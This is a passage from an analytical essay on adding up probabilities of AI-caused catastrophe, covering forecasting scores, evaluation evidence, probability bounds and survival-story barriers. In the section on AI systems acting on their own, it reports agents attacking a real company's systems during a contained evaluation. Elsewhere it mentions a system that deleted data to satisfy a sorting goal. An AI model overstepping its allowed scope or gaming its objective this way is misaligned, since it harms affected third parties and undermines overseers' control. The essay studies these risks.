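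Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were about equally accurate. This weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They distrust all the figures, but say that anyone who must use them should prefer the superforecasters' figures, because forecasting experts usually predict more accurately than specialists. They could still point out that accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with a participant's estimate of long-term risk.

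The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress may matter more, because they had also said how progress would affect their estimates. During the tournament, those who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median 0.225 per cent chance of extinction through AI by 2100. When asked in the survey to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, they gave a median of 1 per cent. A superforecaster who now expects faster progress should therefore move towards the higher figure, though it is still well below the 6 per cent that the experts gave on the same assumption.

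### Can a track record settle it?

A forecaster who can't explain a probability estimate might still ask to be trusted because their past forecasts were accurate. Two common scores measure that accuracy.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave rain an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores about −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it stays dry, and scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who gives an event no chance and then sees it happen scores minus infinity, and no number of later successes can offset that.

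Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither score can be used to detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never reports less than 1 per cent. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it takes before F has a 95 per cent chance of also having the better average score.

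Write ε for G's floor, which is 0.01.

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, and these make up a share ε of all events.
2. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events it is therefore about ε², or 0.0001, under the first score and ε³, or 0.000001, under the second.
3. Luck makes scores vary from one event to the next, with a variance of about 0.1. Over N forecasts, luck moves the average by about √(0.1/N).
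4. F's advantage shows only when N is large enough for luck to have a smaller effect than that advantage. This requires about 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score, which is a hundred million, and about 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, which is a trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but the huge numbers assume that F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99 out of 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. About a hundred thousand shared questions would be enough under either score. Roughly a thousand of those would concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent. G's forecasts imply that ten of these events will happen, when on average only five will.

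A gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. Suppose somebody gives a 1 per cent probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1 per cent were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 per cent. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this sort of error undetectable.

Their conclusion about AI still holds, but for a different reason. To test a forecaster this way, we would need hundreds of separate rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe and whose forecast deadlines have passed. We have nothing like that, and skill at forecasting rare coups or earthquakes may not carry over to AI.

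### Reasons to suspect inflated numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting, and both groups then spend their time among others who agree with them. The infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens gives an unsure forecaster another reason to choose a figure at the high end of the plausible range.

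The objection about the penalty is weaker than the others. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of the plausible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a danger is negligible, and gives the other 10 per cent to its having a 5 per cent chance of happening, should report 0.5 per cent. That is higher than the probability the forecaster thinks most likely, but it is the correct number to add to a total.

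titotal describes a mistake that is more damaging to the aggregation argument. An imaginary friend, Ed, knows nothing about volcanoes, and somebody asks him how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks that 99 per cent confidence in a quiet half-century would be arrogant, so he says 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so he is too high by a factor of about 700. This is the reluctance to write down a zero that troubled Chau's commenter. It does limited harm to a single forecast, but a long list of entries that each get 1 per cent out of modesty will produce an alarming total from ignorance alone.

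Other biases lower estimates of risk. titotal mentions the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the past, and the wish to avoid frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave such biases out because they think people who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it means that their essay doesn't show whether the best estimate is higher or lower than the published ones. A reader commenting on the essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can hardly be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase it.

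### Two replies

Tokson argues that the estimates have some basis because each component of the scenario has precedents, though he grants that nobody has seen AI cause an extinction. AI systems already beat people at chess and Go, so one can ask how far that trend will go. Systems have also pursued the wrong goal. One that was supposed to sort data quickly learned to delete all of it, because that was quickest. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

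These precedents show that each step is possible, so the whole idea can't be dismissed as science fiction, but they don't establish how likely each step is. We can't work out from the number of misbehaving chatbots whether a much more capable system has a 5 or a 50 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned. The comparison with other species also depends on which species we pick, since rats have thrived alongside people.

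Tokson's other reply is that governments regularly regulate without exact figures, as they have with climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater. This is a good answer to the view that policy must wait for precise numbers, but it gives limited support to the aggregation argument, which depends on adding up at least rough estimates.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends the numerical estimates themselves. She discloses that she worked at Metaculus, a forecasting website, when she wrote it. She first argues that words are worse than numbers because people interpret them differently. An American intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "highly likely" meant and got widely different answers. "Negligible", the word Narayanan and Kapoor use to describe AI risk, is just as vague.

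She also cites a useful forecast of an event with no obvious reference class. In December 2021 the forecasters on Metaculus gave Russia a 34 per cent chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They reached 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while some newspaper commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasting in geopolitics, where forecasters, unlike those predicting an AI catastrophe, have past wars to learn from and soon find out whether they were right.

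Hickman is more persuasive about warning signs. She suggests that people who disagree should say how much a particular event, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day, would change their minds. In her example, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

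Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's performance at real work, and many of Hickman's warning signs are events of that kind.

### What the evidence from 2026 changes

Evidence about what AI can do has grown much faster than evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Most of the evidence about capabilities bears on only one step in the chain of events that would lead to a catastrophe, so it is best to identify which step.

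#### Biological attacks

There is now a randomized experiment on the pathogen pathway. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI chatbots. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were told only the goal of each task, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

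Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so the trial found no significant benefit. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, and had a higher success rate at almost every intermediate step. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

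Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot from mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist. We can infer little from it about later models, or about a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult stage. The participants also didn't have to obtain a dangerous pathogen, hide from the police or spread a disease, so the trial leaves most of the chain as uncertain as before.

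#### Cyberattacks

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

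In February the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating, and point out that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. This may be a reason to doubt that Anthropic's model is special, but it also means that at least two companies have a model with these capabilities.

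The cyber ranges are easier than many real targets. They have no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. The institute says it can't tell how well the models would do against well-defended systems. Even a successful attack on a real company would fall far short of a catastrophe. To kill ten million people, attackers would probably have to disable essential services in many places and keep them down while others tried to restore them, which no cyber range tests.

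Crime figures show actual harm, though very little of it resembles mass death. The Forecasting Research Institute cites FBI reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

#### AI systems acting on their own

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company's systems during what should have been a contained evaluation. This makes it much harder to argue that AI systems attack real targets only when somebody tells them to, and a test range cannot provide such evidence. But the incident fell far short of the threshold for a catastrophe, and the agents were not trying to take over the world.

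How far an AI incident should change anyone's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe depends on how much more likely the incident was if a catastrophe is coming than if not. Suppose it had a 60 per cent chance of happening by now if a catastrophe is coming, and a 20 per cent chance if not. Seeing it happen should then triple the odds someone gives to a catastrophe. Someone who began at 1 per cent should move to about 3 per cent, and someone who began at one in a million should move to about three in a million. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 10,000, and it would take a long run of such evidence to bring them close together.

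The newest material on accidental war and slow social collapse is mainly forecasts. The median expert in the 2026 survey sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast rests on judgment alone, and the outcome, though grave, would not be the irreversible collapse that the list describes.

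### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a procedure for assessing dangers with no history. They think the deepest problem is that analysts have not imagined many of the events whose probabilities they need to estimate. People also tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is about the worst that can happen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

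The procedure divides the work among three groups. A team of speculators writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, including what caused each catastrophe and what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Finally, decision-makers combine the results into a few summary figures. The groups repeat the process regularly, and the underwriters' questions help the speculators improve the next set of scenarios.

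The model for this is an exercise the US government already runs under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. In 2024 it asked insurers to imagine a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, in a light wind from the south-west. They had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

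Carpenter and colleagues begin their mathematics with a standard insurance formula, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, each Z is the damage from one of them, and X(t) is the total damage. If a type of disaster happens once in 200 years on average and does $500 billion of damage each time, the expected damage is $2.5 billion a year. An estimate based only on past events would be zero until the first disaster happened.

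The authors stress that speculators and underwriters should work independently. This seems wise, since someone who has spent weeks on a frightening story is badly placed to judge how likely it is. The authors also expect the procedure to calm some fears, because a scenario that sounds plausible in outline may seem much less plausible once someone has to write down every step.

Asking underwriters to price each scenario would probably produce better-reasoned estimates than a survey does, and a sceptic could see which step to challenge. But the Atlanta exercise asked insurers only how much damage the bomb would do, not how likely it was. For AI, the likelihood is the part in dispute, and underwriters have no more past catastrophes to learn from than anyone else. An underwriter who prices a scenario as an exercise also risks very little, whereas an insurer that sells a policy loses money if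 it sets the price too low.

The procedure may be most useful for the last entry on the list, the dangers that nobody has described. Each new scenario gives one of these dangers its own entry, where people can examine it, although no one can tell how many remain.

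## Adding the probabilities together

The combined probability is the chance that at least one of the catastrophes on the list happens in the stated period. Adding up the probabilities of all the pathways gives the highest combined probability they allow. The true figure may be lower, because some of the catastrophes could happen together.

### The limits on the total

For two catastrophes, A and B, the rule is:

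P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term corrects for double-counting the futures in which both catastrophes happen. It can't be less than zero, so the combined probability is at most the sum of the two. It also can't be more than the smaller probability, because the two catastrophes can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens at all, so the combined probability is at least the larger of the two. The same limits apply to a list of any length, so the total lies between the largest probability on the list and the sum of all of them.

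This example uses six pathways with invented probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per cent over the next ten years. In 1,000 imagined versions of those ten years, the six catastrophes happen in 10, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2 versions respectively, which makes 30 catastrophes. If no version contains more than one, 30 of the 1,000 versions contain a catastrophe and the combined probability is 3 per cent. If the five less likely catastrophes happen only in the ten versions that contain the most likely one, the combined probability is 1 per cent.

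If the pathways are independent, one multiplies the chances that each catastrophe fails to happen and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.997 × 0.998) = 2.96 per cent

This is almost the same as the sum, because two unlikely events rarely coincide by chance.

The pathways probably aren't independent. Very rapid AI progress, for instance, could make several of them more likely at once. The table shows how the total changes when all six catastrophes depend on one shared condition.

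| How the six catastrophes are related | Chance of at least one | Average number, if any happen |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen in the same decade | 3.0% | 1 |
| They are independent | 2.96% | 1.01 |
| All need a condition that has a 10% chance, and are otherwise independent | 2.66% | 1.1 |
| All need a condition that has a 2% chance, and are otherwise independent | 1.68% | 1.8 |
| The smaller five happen only when the largest does | 1.0% | 3 |

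A shared cause has to be extreme to lower the total probability much. Even if all the danger lies in a scenario with a 10 per cent chance, the total falls by only about a tenth. The real dependence may well be weaker. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, so the danger was not confined to the rapid scenario.

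Dependence between the catastrophes can divide this total by at most three, whereas careful people's estimates of a single catastrophe's probability can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. A critic of the aggregation argument will therefore usually achieve more by disputing the individual probabilities than by disputing how they are added.

One disaster can also change the chance of another. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would make a later plague deadlier, and an early disaster might frighten governments into banning the systems that would have caused the next one. Neither effect can push the chance of at least one disaster above the sum of the entries, provided that each entry allows for it. But someone estimating the plague entry will naturally assume that hospitals are working, and may set it too low.

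### Expected losses

A decision-maker may care more about the expected loss, which is the average damage over all possible futures, than about the chance that something happens. Suppose each of the six catastrophes would kill 20 million people, whatever else happened. The 1,000 versions of the decade contain 30 catastrophes and therefore 600 million deaths, an average of 600,000 per version. That average stays the same however the 30 catastrophes are distributed. If they are bunched together, fewer versions go wrong but more people die in each of those.

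So a sceptic who shows that the pathways have one cause lowers the combined probability without lowering the expected number of deaths, but only if the losses are separate. Humanity can die out only once, so if every pathway ended in extinction, lowering the combined probability from 3 per cent to 1 per cent would also cut the expected loss by two-thirds. Smaller losses can overlap too, since a second attack on a power station that is already out of action does little extra harm. Losses can also compound, as with the plague and the hospitals, and then the expected loss is higher when disasters happen together.

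How much a rule lowers the combined probability depends on how the pathways are related. Suppose a rule completely removes a pathway with a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the pathways are independent, the combined probability falls by 0.49 percentage points. If that catastrophe happens only when the largest one does, the combined probability doesn't fall at all, though the rule still prevents 100,000 expected deaths. In the second case, a supporter who quotes only the combined probability would make the rule look worthless.

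### Risks that recur every year

The length of the period also affects the total. If a catastrophe has a probability p each year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.3 per cent a year, this comes to about 3 per cent in ten years and 26 per cent in a hundred.

People find it hard to see how small risks accumulate. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the example of seat belts. Only about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, so going without a belt on any one trip seemed reasonable. Over 50 years of driving, or some 40,000 trips, the chance of death rose to about 1 per cent and the chance of at least one disabling injury to 33 per cent. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures favoured seat belts more than people who thought about one trip at a time.

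The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. Car trips roughly fit these assumptions, but AI probably doesn't, because the systems and the defences against them both keep changing. Some risks are also concentrated in a single event. Slovic and colleagues mention that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled. It would be a mistake to apply that rate again in every year of the dam's life. If the danger from AI comes mainly from a single transition, such as the first system able to outwit its operators, compounding it over a century makes the same mistake.

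Uncertainty about the yearly risk also makes the years dependent on one another. Somebody who says 0.3 per cent might mean that there is a 90 per cent chance that the danger is imaginary and a 10 per cent chance that it is 3 per cent a year. This averages 0.3 per cent in the first year but gives a total of only about 9.5 per cent over a century, because an imaginary danger stays imaginary however long one waits. A constant, independent risk of 0.3 per cent a year would give about 26 per cent. A figure for a hundred years therefore needs a separate argument that the risk would persist.

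### Do large systems push probabilities towards zero or one?

Chau objected in From the New World that probabilities in large systems tend towards zero or one. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. His less trivial example comes from random graphs, which are networks of points joined at random. A Hamiltonian path is a route that visits every point exactly once. In a large network, the chance that one exists jumps from almost zero to almost one as the connections pass a certain density. He thinks that even in very complex systems, probabilities are close to zero or one outside a narrow range of conditions.

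The coins illustrate a chain, in which every step has to succeed. The aggregation argument is about whether at least one thing will go wrong, and the chance that at least one of 20 coins lands heads is more than 999,999 in a million. So the size of a system doesn't favour either side of the debate. The random graph is a better example, but its threshold is reassuring only if we know which side of it we are on. Someone 97 per cent sure that AI falls on the safe side should still put the risk at around 3 per cent. Chau's threshold is in effect the shared condition in the table above.

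Chau says that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions began with rapid innovation and then ran into diminishing returns, well before they produced anything like superintelligence. This is a reason to lower the probability of an AI system overpowering its makers. It matters much less for the probability of a terrorist using an AI model as a laboratory assistant, because that would not require superintelligence.

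Chau also reports a counterargument from Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher. However large a system is, the person reasoning about it is a small system that might be mistaken, which limits how confident anyone should be. Nanda is a firm atheist, for example, but he would not put the probability of changing his mind after long thought as low as 10⁻²⁰. Chau replies that historical patterns and mathematical models already rest on a great deal of evidence, and that a critic must produce contrary evidence or identify a definite flaw in the method to overturn them. He thinks Nanda's reasoning is better suited to metaphysical questions, where evidence is hard to collect.

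Nanda seems to be right about this, and research on ordinary factual questions supports him. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were correct. They were right 73 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90 per cent of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Experts can do badly too. Seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment would have to be to make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

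The physicist John Holdren, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, made a similar point about nuclear reactors. He thought they were so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis made the tiny calculated probability of an accident meaningless. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong and the risk is really 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error.

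That figure is a hundred thousand times higher than the model's but a hundred times lower than the 1 per cent minimum that Chau objects to. He is right that no such minimum exists. The possibility of error raises each entry only by the chance of the error multiplied by the risk if the error has occurred. The same error could affect every entry, so adding a separate allowance for it to each of 50 pathways may count the same doubt 50 times.

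### Many weak reasons to expect safety

Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, adds up reasons for thinking that AI won't kill us. He argues that people who predict doom must be right about every step of their story, while a sceptic needs only one good objection. If ten objections each have a 20 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

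He then lists eight reasons, with probabilities that he cheerfully says he made up:

- Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns (25 per cent).
- Alignment is fairly easy (30 per cent).
- AI systems will seek power only if somebody programs them to (25 per cent).
- AI will simply be benevolent (10 per cent).
- It will find people worth negotiating with (10 per cent).
- Powerful AI systems will keep one another in check (10 per cent).
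- AI research will stagnate (35 per cent).
- We misunderstand what intelligence is (35 per cent).

Treating these as independent gives an 88 per cent chance that at least one is right, which leaves a 12 per cent chance of doom. He allows a 40 per cent chance that nothing could prevent it, and a 40 per cent chance that politics would block a solution. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.6 and 0.6 gives about a 4 per cent chance of a disaster that people could avert.

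The method is legitimate, but it relies much more on independence than the aggregation argument does. By the limits derived above, the chance that at least one of his reasons is correct lies between 35 per cent, the largest entry, and 100 per cent, because the entries sum to more than that. The risk of doom could therefore be anything from 0 to 65 per cent. The total for the six small pathways, by contrast, was between 1 and 3 per cent however much they depended on one another.

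Hanania admits that his third reason may be part of the second and that the first and last are similar. If we drop the third and merge the first and last into one entry of 35 per cent, the risk of doom rises from 12 to 22 per cent, and his 4 per cent becomes nearly 8. He replies that there are more ways to divide the reasons than to combine them, and that spelling out every way of solving alignment would make the case for doom look weaker. But dividing a reason doesn't add probability unless the original estimate left something out. Adding probability for each part repeats the mistake of splitting one danger into several entries, except that it understates the risk instead of overstating it.

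Some of his reasons wouldn't guarantee safety even if they were true. Diminishing returns to intelligence would not rule out disaster if millions of AI systems of roughly human ability controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Nearly all the reasons concern an AI that turns on humanity, but if alignment proves easy, an AI system may perfectly obey a terrorist. The other catastrophes on the list would become much less likely only if AI progress came to a lasting halt or if intelligence can do less than expected.

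A reader commenting under the essay argues the reverse, that AI could kill us in many ways, each with some probability, and that only one of them has to happen. The reader takes this as proof that the whole approach is flawed. But it seems that both calculations can be correct, because Hanania's reasons lower the probability of one pathway, and the aggregation argument then adds that pathway to the rest. His conclusion also does little to refute the aggregation argument. He thinks 4 per cent is high enough that people should work on the problem, though he wants them to look for technical fixes rather than lobby for government control of the industry.

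### Barriers that must all fail

Three philosophers have developed a more careful version of this idea. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
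- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They compare these four barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only if the holes line up. They use the comparison to argue that the risk is substantial, though the need for all four barriers to fail might look like an objection to the aggregation argument.

They multiply the barriers' chances of failing, as with the steps of the pathogen chain. The table lists their example stories and the chance that each comes true if the earlier ones have failed.

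| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think that each story faces serious difficulties, so the strong optimist is unreasonable and the risk is at least 5 per cent or so. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75 per cent, if neither plateau happens, to keep the total risk below 5 per cent.

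A forecaster who gives each of the four stories a 53 per cent chance gets a total risk just under 5 per cent, and 69 per cent for each brings it below 1 per cent. One can therefore reach a fairly low risk without being certain of any story, so the table doesn't show that only an unreasonable optimist could reject the 5 per cent figure. The authors also concede that there may be other survival stories. A fifth with an even chance of success would halve every figure in the last column.

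The 5 per cent can't go straight into a list like the one above, either. It covers a few thousand years, and their definition of destruction includes humans losing the ability to control their own destiny. Spread evenly over 2,000 years, it would be about 0.026 per cent a decade, but there is little reason to expect an even spread.

#### When barriers fail together

If pathways tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than if they were independent, but if barriers tend to fail together, the chance that all of them fail is higher. Four barriers that each fail half the time will all fail 6.25 per cent of the time if they are independent, and up to 50 per cent of the time if they are not. Engineers worry about common-mode failures, in which one unforeseen cause disables several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. Slovic and colleagues describe this as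 a major difficulty in assessing reactors.

Conditional probabilities allow for this, but only if the forecaster pictures the right situation. For oversight, that means picturing a world where AI is already extremely powerful and has dangerous goals, and no ban is in force, rather than today's chatbots.

One barrier can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They think preventing an accident may lower the chance of a ban that would have saved more people, though they don't conclude that we should let accidents happen.

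Both structures appear in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to work out how a system could fail. According to a University of Nottingham presentation, the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the causes below it does, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all the causes below it do. A fault tree for AI catastrophe would have an OR gate at the top, joining the pathways, and an AND gate under most of them, joining the barriers that have to fail. A ban on powerful AI might be a barrier in several pathways, while alignment would be a barrier mainly in the one for rogue systems.

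A careful estimator has already accounted for the many barriers to each catastrophe by giving it a low probability. Lowering the total for the same reason would count the barriers twice.

### How the length of a list changes the estimate

In the calculations so far, each catastrophe's probability is a given, but people's estimates of these probabilities depend on how the overall risk is divided into separate catastrophes.

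Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. One group of college students saw six main causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a branch for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch accounted for. Two more groups saw versions with three of the six causes missing, and they added too little to "all other problems" to make up for the missing causes. In one of the shortened versions, that branch should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 per cent, but people gave it 14 per cent. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the gaps.

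In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars failed to start less often. So a list with important gaps will probably give too low a total, and the entry for unnamed dangers won't make up the difference.

Splitting has the opposite effect. Participants attributed about 30 per cent more of the failures to the same set of problems when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. If this carried over to AI, somebody who gave biological attacks a probability of 1 per cent might give attacks by states and attacks by terrorists a combined 1.3 per cent, with no new evidence. The exact figure is an unreliable guide to AI forecasts, since starting a car is a familiar event and the participants were dividing up a fixed total of 100.

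Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that the same event can receive different probabilities under different descriptions. In their model, a description A has a degree of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is:

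s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description into parts usually increases its support, because it brings to mind possibilities that the person had overlooked or given little weight. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" has 98, so the probability of a catastrophe is 2 per cent. If somebody unpacks the catastrophe into a plague, a cyberattack, a takeover and anything else, each with a support of 1, the probability rises to 4 out of 102, or 3.9 per cent.

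Tversky and Koehler also found that people judge an event less probable when its alternative is unpacked. A list of pathways unpacks disaster, and Hanania's eight reasons unpack safety, so each list would tend to move readers toward its author's view even if every item were sound. Cappelen and colleagues unpack safety too but argue that the risk is high, so the psychological effect works against their conclusion.

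The pattern has exceptions. When exactly one of two possibilities must be true, support theory predicts that the probabilities people give them will add up to 100 per cent. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100 per cent. So one can't correct a long list by cutting its total by a standard percentage.

People also tend to overestimate rare dangers when they judge them one at a time, which may matter more here than splitting. Slovic and colleagues compare people's estimates for 41 causes of death in the United States with the actual numbers. The ten rarest causes, which include botulism, fireworks and tornadoes, together killed about 200 people a year, but the estimates for them add up to about 1,800, nine times as many. People underestimated the most common causes, putting deaths from all diseases at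 under 90,000 when the true number was about 1.7 million. The aggregation argument adds up only rare dangers, so these overestimates would accumulate rather than cancel out.

Listing the ways something could go wrong can raise people's estimate of the risk, even when the list is meant to reassure them. In an example from the same paper, an engineer defends burying nuclear waste in a salt bed by going through all the improbable ways radioactivity could escape. Some of the audience go home thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

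### Checking the total against a separate estimate

Since the list affects the answer, it helps to estimate the total twice by different routes.

1. Before looking at the list, write down the chance that AI causes any catastrophe above the threshold in the chosen period.
2. Estimate each entry separately, including the one for unnamed dangers.
3. Find the largest entry and the sum, and see where the first estimate falls.
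4. If the two don't fit, look for the reason before changing either.

A first estimate of 0.5 per cent contradicts the six entries in the example, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the 1 per cent chance of a particular one. A first estimate of 6 per cent is higher than their sum, so the person either has another danger in mind or has set the entries too low.

An estimate of 1.5 per cent is within the limits, but even a shared condition with only a 2 per cent chance of occurring left the total at 1.68 per cent. Someone who believes both the 1.5 per cent estimate and the six entries must therefore think the catastrophes are even more closely linked, and should be able to name the cause. If they can't, some of the entries are probably too high, or the 1.5 per cent estimate is too low.

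The first estimate may be too low, because people who judge a danger as a whole forget some of the ways it could happen, just as the students forgot about the ignition. It is better to weigh the two figures by the evidence for each. An entry deserves more weight than a general impression if it rests on a laboratory trial or a record of past attacks, and less if it rests only on a reluctance to write zero. When neither figure has much evidence behind it, an honest estimator would report both, as a range from 1.5 to 3 per cent.

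## Deciding which probabilities are too small to count

The total of 1.5 to 3 per cent depends on counting every entry on the list. A sceptic could answer that nobody plans for a 0.2 per cent chance and leave out the small entries. People ignore many small dangers, as when they cross roads without working out the odds, and a government that investigated every conceivable hazard would have no time for the serious ones.

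A de minimis threshold is a probability below which a decision-maker ignores a risk. Regulators have a legal reason to want one. Fiksel explains in *De Minimis Risk* that American statutes on environmental and technological risk often make absolute demands that nobody can realistically meet. These demands hamper the agencies that have to apply them, particularly when a risk is low and long-lasting.

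### What the thresholds measure

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) and *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discuss several proposed thresholds. The highest threshold in the table is about 200 billion times the lowest, and the thresholds measure different things.

| Threshold | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon, an 18th-century naturalist | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day |
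| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician | How much likelier a man is to die within a day at 47 than at 37 |
| 1 in a million | A common example, still disputed | A risk over a whole lifetime |
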